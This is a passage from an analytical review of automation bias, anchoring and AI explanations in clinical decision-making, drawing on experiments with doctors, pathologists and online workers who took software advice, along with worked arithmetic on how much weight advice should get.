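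*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that one group of doctors both trusted wrong outputs and distrusted correct ones. When a language model reasoned without external tools, 27.4% of the outputs they trusted were wrong, and 52.9% of those they distrusted were right. The paper's counts imply that they trusted 67 of 100 wrong outputs and distrusted 37 of 215 correct ones, or about a sixth. Unjustified trust therefore seems to have been the bigger problem, though the percentages suggest the opposite because they are calculated from the outputs doctors trusted or distrusted rather than from all wrong or correct outputs. These results may not carry over to practice, because a doctor's opinion of an output isn't the same as a decision about a patient.

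### Errors corrected and correct diagnoses lost

Advice that is nearly always right can do far more good than harm even if people are bad at resisting its mistakes. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) give enough detail to compare the good with the harm in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Thirteen doctors at a hospital in Seoul each diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums, first alone and then, three months later, with suggestions from software that was right about the main diagnosis for 95% of the images. The software gave no explanation or indication of certainty.

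Across 1,300 assessments, the doctors corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. The software had disagreed with the doctor's correct first diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases, so the total overstates how often it misled them. In the other 33, the software had agreed with the doctor, and following its advice would have preserved the right answer. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 losses to ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

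Those 13 cases are just 1% of all assessments, but doctors seldom received wrong advice that contradicted a correct first diagnosis. Judging by the published counts, this happened between 41 and 46 times, so doctors gave up a correct diagnosis about 30% of the times they faced such advice. That is close to the rates of 28% and 39% among the lay people who used Ada and ChatGPT in Kopka and colleagues' experiment. The doctors benefited so much because the software was accurate. Their decisions would have been much less safe with a system that was often wrong for one group of patients.

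The same arithmetic limits what larger trials can show. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses in 5,264 assisted readings, and the software was wrong in 120. Even if the pathologists had followed every software mistake, only 2.3% of readings would have been affected.

Experience changed how the doctors in Seoul used the advice.

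| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the software | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Correct with the software | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted advice that contradicted their first diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct after rejecting such advice | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

The professors were the most sceptical of the advice. They began well ahead of the senior residents in accuracy but finished behind them, because most of the advice they rejected was right. Junior residents rejected advice less often, and when they did, they were wrong five times out of six.

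These gains may not carry over fully to everyday clinical work. Every doctor assessed the images without the software first, so some of the improvement could reflect practice or memory of them. The set included only photographs on which two specialists had independently agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases, and it contained no completely normal ears. Doctors typically spent three seconds on an image, with or without the software.

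### Experience, time pressure and workload

Other studies of medical images also suggest that experienced readers resist false suggestions better. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with scans on which an AI system had marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI system but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 46.7%. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't show that experts are immune, and false suggestions did sway the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

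In aviation, experience appears to offer less protection against automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone doesn't remove it. Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report.

The difference may lie in what the person has to do to catch the error. A specialist who looks at a suspicious spot on a scan can recognize it as a harmless branching of an artery, so expertise makes the advice easier to check. But knowing how to read a gauge doesn't help a pilot who isn't looking at it. By this reasoning, an experienced triage nurse should be better than a new one at rejecting a visible suggestion that contradicts the patient's symptoms, but may be no better at noticing that a warning is missing. No experiment described here tested this prediction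 in triage.

Researchers also count errors differently, which makes it hard to compare levels of expertise across studies. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with residents, classifies an answer as automation bias if it matches the software's wrong suggestion. Novices make more of these mistakes even without the software, so this count can make them look more susceptible to advice than they are.

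The evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is weaker than its frequent mention suggests. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites reviews that found more automation bias when people, including experienced practitioners, had to decide quickly. Time pressure could plausibly have this effect because checking takes time, but it can also increase errors unrelated to the software. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary the time limit both with and without advice.

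Findings on workload conflict more directly. Parasuraman and Manzey predict more complacency when other tasks compete for attention. But Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, and interruptions made no difference to the students writing prescriptions. Both can be true if people skip checks for more than one reason. A busy nurse may not have time to look at the blood pressure, and an unhurried doctor may still avoid redoing a difficult assessment. Emergency triage gives staff both reasons, especially when a patient has several illnesses and the waiting room is full.

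## Anchoring and the weight people give to advice

A nurse who reads the whole chart and examines the patient carefully can still make a judgement that is too close to the software's. Anchoring can explain this kind of error, which is harder to recognise than a failure to check because good advice should change people's judgements. Before calling a shift toward the advice a bias, one has to work out how large the shift should have been.

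### A number from a wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

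The starting numbers were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, so the wheel had a weight of about 0.36. Its weight should have been zero, since the spin gave no information about the United Nations.

People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then not raised the result enough. A triage nurse's first impression of a patient could anchor the nurse's later judgment in the same way, even without software.

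Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too early. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) summarises later research, which added that adjusting takes effort and that people tend to stop at the first plausible value. The doctor in the earlier example, who saw a survival chance of 30%, may have stopped at 45% because it was the first figure that seemed plausible.

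The other account is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. A doctor who reads "30%" thinks of reasons why the patient might die, such as his age and failing kidneys. Those reasons are then fresher in her mind than the good signs when she makes her own estimate. She may give the good signs too little weight even if she has read about all of them.

If people adjust too little because adjusting is tiring, more time or a stronger incentive should help. Paying people for accuracy in the wheel experiment didn't help, which is some evidence against this explanation, though people who don't know the answer may not know how much further to adjust. If selective recall is the cause, extra time will help only people who use it to recall evidence against the anchor.

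### How anchoring differs from automation bias

A nurse who skips the search for information tends to copy the advice, while one who checks tends to decide on the evidence. With anchoring, a nurse's judgment shifts partway toward the advice even after a full check. The average weight given to advice can't distinguish these patterns, because it is 0.5 whether half the doctors copy the software and half ignore it or every doctor moves halfway. Individual weights are more informative. In Laxar and colleagues' study, doctors ignored the survival estimate in 30% of cases and typically moved halfway toward it in the rest, which looks more like anchoring than copying.

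Anchoring should also occur whether the advice comes from a machine, a colleague or a wheel of fortune. But anchoring pulls a judgement toward something the person has been shown, so it doesn't obviously explain omission errors, in which the system shows nothing.

### How far advice should move someone

Suppose that a patient's true chance of survival is *t*. A doctor's own estimate is *t* + *e*, where her error *e* averages zero over many patients and has variance *s*². The software's estimate is *t* + *b* + *d*, where *b* is a constant bias and the remaining error *d* averages zero and has variance *a*². The two errors *e* and *d* are independent. If the doctor gives the advice a weight of *w*, her final estimate is

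(1 − *w*)(*t* + *e*) + *w*(*t* + *b* + *d*) = *t* + (1 − *w*)*e* + *wd* + *wb*

and her average squared error is

(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²(*a*² + *b*²)

The first part, which comes from her own errors, shrinks as she gives the advice more weight, while the part that comes from the software grows. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*s*² + 2*w*(*a*² + *b*²) = 0

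*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*² + *b*²)

If *s*, *a* and *b* are all 10 percentage points, the best weight is 100/300, or one third. Without the bias, it would be one half. The table gives other cases for a doctor whose own estimates have a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 10 points.

| Advice | Best weight | Bias left in the final estimate | Typical error of the final estimate |
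|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 10, no bias | 0.50 | 0 | 7.1 |
| *a* = 10, bias of 10 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| *a* = 10, bias of 20 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| *a* = 20, bias of 10 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

In every row, the doctor does better with the advice than without it. But if the advice is biased, she takes on part of the bias, equal to *w* × *b*, even if she weights the advice perfectly. She could subtract the bias if she knew its size and direction. Otherwise, she can avoid it entirely only by ignoring the advice, which would make her less accurate overall.

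The formula assumes that the doctor and the software make unrelated errors, but they often rely on the same chart and so will make some of the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight in the second row falls from a third to a quarter, because the advice partly repeats what she already thought.

The last two rows have the same best weight, but the less consistent adviser passes on less bias. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* (Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied, 2025) reports a similar result from a computer simulation of police officers who receive advice about residents. Random variation in the advice weakened the effect of its bias on the officers' decisions, particularly when the bias was extreme. The simulation involved no real people, so it shows only that the effect is possible. It suggests that consistent software could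 spread a bias more effectively than a less predictable colleague with the same bias.

### When sensible trust harms a small group

The calculation is less reassuring when the bias affects only some patients. Suppose the software understates survival by 20 points for a tenth of patients and is unbiased for the rest. The doctor knows this but can't tell which patients are affected. The squared bias averages 40 across all patients, so the best single weight for her to give the software's advice is 100/240, or about 0.42.

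At that weight, her typical error falls from 10 points to 7.2 for most patients but rises to 11 for the affected tenth. Her estimates for that tenth are 8.3 points too low on average. The advice makes her estimates for these patients worse even though she gives it the weight that works best across all her patients, and neither skips a check nor adjusts too little.

This makes it hard to prove anchoring from the weight of advice alone. A weight of 0.33, the median in Laxar and colleagues' study, would be ideal in the second row of the table, too low in the first and too high in the third. Stronger evidence would be people giving weight to advice they had good reason to ignore, like the number on the wheel, or giving bad advice the same weight as good advice when they knew enough to tell the two apart.

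### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether the source of advice matters to doctors. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had produced them and others that an experienced radiologist had.

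The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to accuracy among radiologists (P = 0.18) or the other doctors (P = 0.08). Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both groups, whichever label it had. A hospital therefore can't assume that staff who criticize its software won't be misled by its mistakes.

The result fits anchoring and is hard to explain by a special faith in machines. But nobody worked without advice, so the gap in accuracy overstates the harm, as in the mammography experiment. A choice of diagnosis also can't show a partial shift toward the advice, as a numerical estimate would. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored the doctors and led them to look for features that confirmed it, but they did not test this. The gap was especially large in two cases where the abnormality lay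 in an area that readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of a lung, so doctors may simply not have looked there.

It is unsettled whether people generally treat human and machine advice alike, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which tests AI agents instead of doctors. Some researchers have found that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, while others have found that people rely more on machines.

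Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but two cases of wrong advice per person are too few to show that the radiologists differed in this way. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases and 28% gave the right one in both, which implies that they were right about half the time. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of being right in each case, 25% would have got both wrong and 25% both right, which is close to what happened.

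Doctors typically ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, but participants in this experiment saw the suggestion along with the X-ray. This difference is one argument for having users record their own judgement before a system shows its advice.

### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both harmful switches and how far AI advice pulled numerical estimates. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with predictions from a real AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, participants had only ten seconds each for half the images.

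The researchers classified estimates as right or wrong using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, the participant switched to the software's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. Dividing by the 67 switches would give 57%. The best measure of resistance is the rate among cases in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first estimate. That rate must also be above 7%, because there were fewer than 560 such cases.

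The harmful switches outnumbered the helpful ones even though the numerical estimates improved. With AI support, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. A system can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while moving some to the wrong side of the threshold that determines treatment.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring with a statistical model that predicted each participant's final estimate from their first estimate and the software's prediction. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The software's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. So participants seem to have given less weight to worse advice, but not to have ignored it.

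As in Laxar and colleagues' study, nobody took a second look without the software, so these weights probably overstate its influence. A second look and the software's prediction both tend to be near the truth, so the model would give the software some weight even if the pathologist had ignored it. If the errors in the two looks were unrelated, the software was as accurate as the first look and the images varied widely, the model would give the first look and the software's prediction a weight of about a half each, even if the pathologist never saw the prediction. People probably repeat some of their own errors, which would lower the software's apparent weight. Some of the 38 harmful switches may also be ordinary variation between two looks, as most of the lost diagnoses in Yi and colleagues' study of eardrums were.

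### What time pressure changes

Harmful switches were equally common with and without the time limit in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment (19 of 280 assessments in each condition). The estimates in these cases were further from the truth under the limit (27.8 points against 19.4), which the researchers interpret as more severe automation bias. With so few cases and such varied errors, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (P about 0.2 by a rough calculation).

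The weight participants gave the software's advice rose from 0.41 without the time limit to 0.48 with it. On a related scale from 0 to 1, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (P = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues call this stronger anchoring, but relying more on the software could also be sensible. Participants working alone were less accurate when they had to hurry, and people should give advice more weight when their own estimates get worse. If the software's errors were as large as the participants' errors without a time limit, the best weight under the formula would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56, roughly the increase the researchers observed.

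Rastogi and colleagues designed an experiment in which people knew enough to reject wrong advice. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as absences and past failures. The workers then made 36 predictions with an AI model's answer on the screen. For eight students, the researchers reversed the model's correct answer. The predictions came in blocks of nine, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student in each block, and workers couldn't move on early.

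The workers disagreed with 48% of the reversed answers when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with only about 10% of the other answers, whatever the time limit, so extra time did not just make them disagree more often in general. Rastogi and colleagues regard this as support for insufficient adjustment, since people with more time moved further from the anchor.

But a worker with more time can also read more of the student's record, so the same pattern would appear if workers with less time skipped checks. The workers could only answer "pass" or "fail", so the results can't show partial shifts in their judgment. They also had reason to trust the model, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, but only 58% of the answers shown in the test were right. Even with 25 seconds, they accepted a third of the reversed answers. The study had no group working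 without the model, so it is unclear how many of those mistakes they would have made anyway.

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the model's confidence was low and less when it was high. People performed about as well overall as they did when the time was divided in other ways, but they rejected more of the model's wrong answers when its confidence was low and they were shown this. A system with a consistent bias may have high confidence in its wrong answers, in which case this method would give triage staff less time to catch them.

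### Doctors who give AI too little weight

Other research suggests that experts often give AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists who received AI predictions about X-rays. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own assessments, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. Because the two overlapped, this counted the same evidence twice, which should lead to too much weight on the predictions. The two errors may therefore partly offset each other.

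Kovach and colleagues asked 377 people in the United States to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants estimated the probability, saw an AI recommendation ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21") and then estimated it again. Their estimates moved toward the recommendation by only seven percentage points on average. They moved most when the recommendation contradicted a judgement the participant was sure of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

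People who have good reason to be sure of their own judgement should give advice less weight, because their *s*² is small. The participants' changes in belief better fitted a rule in which people always move a fixed share of the distance from their own belief to a typical belief that agrees with the advice. Under this rule, a nurse who is almost certain that a patient is urgent would move further after a "not urgent" recommendation than an undecided nurse, because she starts further away. The same pattern appeared among participants who knew how accurate the AI was. However, judging ages in photographs is very different from triage, and some participants may have given extreme answers without much thought.

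Whether the advice is positive or negative may also matter. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists who used software to detect blood clots in the lungs during routine hospital work accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Their disagreement with the software fell sharply at first and then levelled off, which could mean that they had learned when to trust it or had become less critical. Accepting negative results more readily can be reasonable if most patients have no clot, but, like trusting a silent sepsis alarm, it risks missing patients the software has missed.

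The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from many fields. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

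If people copied the AI, the combination would perform as well as the AI alone. It performed worse, which means that people rejected good advice or changed it for the worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

People could produce the same pattern in numerical estimates by always giving advice the same weight, such as one third. If a person's typical error is 10 points and the software's is 20, and neither is biased, the combined estimate has a typical error of 9.4, lower than either alone. If the person's error is 20 and the software's is 10, the combined error is 13.7, lower than the person's but higher than the software's. This is only an analogy, since most of the experiments involved choices between options, but it shows that the pattern can arise even if people don't know when the AI is wrong.

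Newer AI does not seem to have changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did most of the searching, selection and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measure of the AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first.

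Giving software too little weight overall does not protect the patients for whom its estimates are biased. In the earlier example, where the software was 20 points too low for a tenth of patients, the best overall weight was 0.42. A doctor who gave it a weight of one third would be underusing it, but her estimates for the affected patients would still be 6.7 points too low on average, and no more accurate than if she had worked alone.

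## Whether explanations help people catch biased advice

A doctor who gives software's advice the same weight for every patient carries part of its bias into her own estimates. An explanation might help her avoid this by showing which of the software's estimates to distrust. If a triage tool rates a breathless man as low-risk and lists "arrived on foot" as the main reason, a nurse can see that the reason is poor and ignore the rating, without having to see hundreds of other patients first. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that explanations should help mostly with systematic errors, because random ones are much harder to identify.

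### Four steps that must all succeed

An explanation can prevent a mistake only if it reflects how the model reached its answer and the clinician reads it, recognises the fault and discounts the advice. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about 41% of the time.

Explanations may not reveal that a model's advice is biased. Most explanations of complex models are post hoc, which means that a separate method estimates afterwards which inputs mattered. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) supports such explanations but also summarises the case against them. Researchers have found that these methods can produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models, and can fail to reveal when a model relies on a meaningless correlation. Even when an explanation does reveal bias,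 people may not have time to use it. Most of the health professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' pandemic simulation felt too rushed to use the explanations.

People may read an accurate explanation of biased advice and find nothing suspicious in it. For the software that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs, an accurate list of reasons might have included earlier hospital stays and current medicines, which are sensible considerations when choosing patients for extra care. An explanation of a single score can reveal an irrelevant reason, but it can't easily show that relevant reasons produce scores that are too low for one group.

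### Heatmaps that highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray

In a trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians an unusually good chance to spot a biased model. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 American states. They read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden, dangerous loss of lung function, and saw each patient's test results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways).

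Participants assessed two patients without AI, then six with an AI model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. For three of the six, one of the scores was biased. The trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, another for heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant encountered only one of these biases.

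The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the scores and 226 to see explanations too. Each explanation was a heatmap, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that most affected the score. For the model biased by age, it highlighted signs such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital clinicians, that the team had considered such faults obvious and expected participants to notice them.

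Participants were right in about 73% of their assessments without advice. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased scores harmed diagnosis far more than the standard scores helped it, and heatmaps made little difference. According to The Hospitalist, most of the harm from biased scores without heatmaps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients didn't have.

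The heatmaps showed the fault, so the failure must have come at one of the other three steps. Participants may have ignored the heatmaps, misread them, or noticed the problem and still trusted the score. Some may also have realized that the model was using age and thought this was reasonable, since pneumonia is more common in old people. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

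The trial is less informative about under-triage. All three biased models overstated the chance of a disease, and heatmaps appeared only when a score was above 50. If a model had wrongly given a sick patient a low score, participants would have seen no explanation.

### The benefit that the trial could have missed

With biased scores, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.2 points better than those who did not. Each participant judged the disease affected by the bias three times. If those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the group sizes, would run from roughly −3 to +7 points. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about seven points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

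The results therefore make it very unlikely that heatmaps undid all of the damage, but heatmaps could have undone up to about two-thirds of it. A hospital might well want a three-point benefit if heatmaps cost almost nothing. To detect a benefit that small with the same design, the study would have needed more than 1,300 clinicians in each group.

The findings may also depend on the setting and the participants. Participants answered an online survey and were younger than clinicians generally. Their job is to decide on treatment, and other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better.

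### Reasons for good and bad recommendations

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of written explanation in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst (0), and participants received the score of the drug they chose. They made five choices alone and 12 with simulated AI advice, which recommended a poor drug four times.

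Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation (a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes), four facts from the patient's history, or specialists' rules of thumb for prescribing.

| Average score (0.357 without advice) | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
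| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Bad advice lowered scores overall, and no explanation clearly prevented this. Participants scored lowest when bad advice came with facts from the patient's history, the only combination that was significantly worse than working alone. But the difference between this score and the score for bad advice with no explanation could easily be due to chance (P about 0.3 by a rough calculation), so the study doesn't show that the facts made bad advice more harmful.

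Jacobs and colleagues told participants that each recommendation came from a different model. This stopped them from forming a general view of the software's accuracy, but it also gave them no reason to look for a recurring fault. The experiment shows how clinicians respond to isolated bad recommendations that come with explanations.

In a larger experiment outside medicine, explanations seemed to make people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 in each condition after exclusions. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and confidence,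 while others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words or a written argument.

Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, workers were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews easy to spot, so workers may have learned to rely on the AI less.

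If an explanation makes people accept all advice more readily, its value depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose it raises a nurse's accuracy by three points when the advice is right and lowers it by ten when the advice is wrong. For patients about whom the advice is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 points. For a group about whom it is right only half the time, her accuracy falls by 3.5 points. The explanation would make the service more accurate on average but less fair.

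Evaluations that use only correct advice can't reveal this harm, because anything that makes participants agree with the advice more often will look like an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct.

### Confidence displays

A system can also show its confidence level for an answer without giving reasons. This is useful only if the confidence levels are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust the confidence scores of their review models because they were poorly calibrated, a common problem with neural networks.

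A triage system's confidence can be well calibrated across all patients but poorly calibrated within a group. Suppose a system shows 90% confidence in its advice for 1,000 patients, and is right for 828 of 900 patients in one group and 72 of 100 in another. It is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. A nurse who trusts the displayed confidence would expect 10 errors in the smaller group, but there are 28.

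This can happen because a model learns its confidence from the same records as its advice. If those records consistently understate how ill a group is, the model's confidence won't reveal the error. Checking calibration separately for each group would expose the problem in the example, but only if the outcomes used for the check were sound. The cost-predicting software passed such a check despite its bias.

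The displays in the two medical experiments showed no sign that the advice might be wrong either. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models gave high scores to every patient in the affected group. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, the predicted chance that the patient would stay on the recommended drug was always 70% to 80%, whether the drug was a good choice or a poor one.

Some people use an AI's confidence as a cut-off for accepting its answers. In Bansal and colleagues' sample of written comments, 90 workers mentioned using the AI's confidence, and about a quarter of them described a threshold above which they were likely to accept its answer. One accepted any answer with a confidence above 85%. Such a rule can filter out doubtful answers, but it doesn't catch any of the errors the AI makes with high confidence.

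Confidence displays could still help when the system is uncertain. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, doctors misled by wrong advice felt less confident, and the researchers argue that software could reinforce such doubts by showing its uncertainty. But if the system reports high confidence in wrong advice, the display would reassure a doctor who was right to hesitate.

### Explanations written by language models

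Language models can support their answers with fluent prose and references, which resemble a colleague's reasoning much more than a heatmap does. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one, they switched to a wrong answer about 35% of the time.

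That rate depended heavily on whether the model's answer carried a supporting citation.

| | Without a citation | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Right at first, resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

With the strictest denominator, the harmful-switch rate was therefore 8% without a citation and 65% with one. Doctors seem to have treated the citation as a reason to believe the answer, whether or not it was right. But the comparison only groups the model's answers by whether they had a citation, so the questions may also have differed, and wrong answers with citations may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. An experiment that added or removed citations at random could separate the effect of the citation from these other differences.

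Expertise may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes work by Xu and colleagues comparing several forms of explanation in the diagnosis of skin conditions. Explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among lay people, but experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice, as they were in most of the imaging studies.

A well-written argument can be a poor guide to the right answer. For each of their logic questions, Bansal and colleagues condensed a textbook's explanation of the correct answer, then wrote arguments of similar tone and length for the wrong ones, so the quality of the writing gave readers little help in choosing between them. A language model can also produce a plausible argument for either a right or a wrong diagnosis, so a nurse has to check its claims against the patient.

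### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In some experiments, explanations improved people's judgements. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. They also relied on the AI more appropriately, as they were more likely to follow it when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports a more surprising benefit among people reading radiology reports. In tasks where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved their judgement to the correct answer.

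Other careful studies have found no added benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the areas behind its answer. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant.

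Differences in how long advice takes to check could explain some of this disagreement. Clinicians have a reason to use an explanation if it lets them verify the advice in much less time than redoing the task. For example, when a heatmap marks a suspected lesion, a radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether the lesion is real. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, a heatmap over the bones could show clinicians that a score was unreliable, but they still had to weigh the history, blood tests and X-ray to work out what was wrong with the patient.

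The workers studied by Bansal and colleagues behaved as this argument predicts. Among those who mentioned using explanations, 17% in the review tasks used them to check the AI's answer, compared with 2% in the logic task. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the logic arguments took more effort to verify. Workers could see at a glance that a highlighted phrase in a review missed the point, but they had to solve much of a logic problem themselves to find the flaw in an argument.

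By the same reasoning, explanations should help more with false alarms than with missed illness. If software flags sepsis because of a high temperature, the nurse can take the temperature again. If it wrongly rates a patient as not urgent, the cause may be something it left out, such as the sudden onset of pain, and checking the listed reasons would not reveal the omission. To find it, she would have to question and examine the patient much as she would without the software.

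## Measures meant to reduce over-reliance

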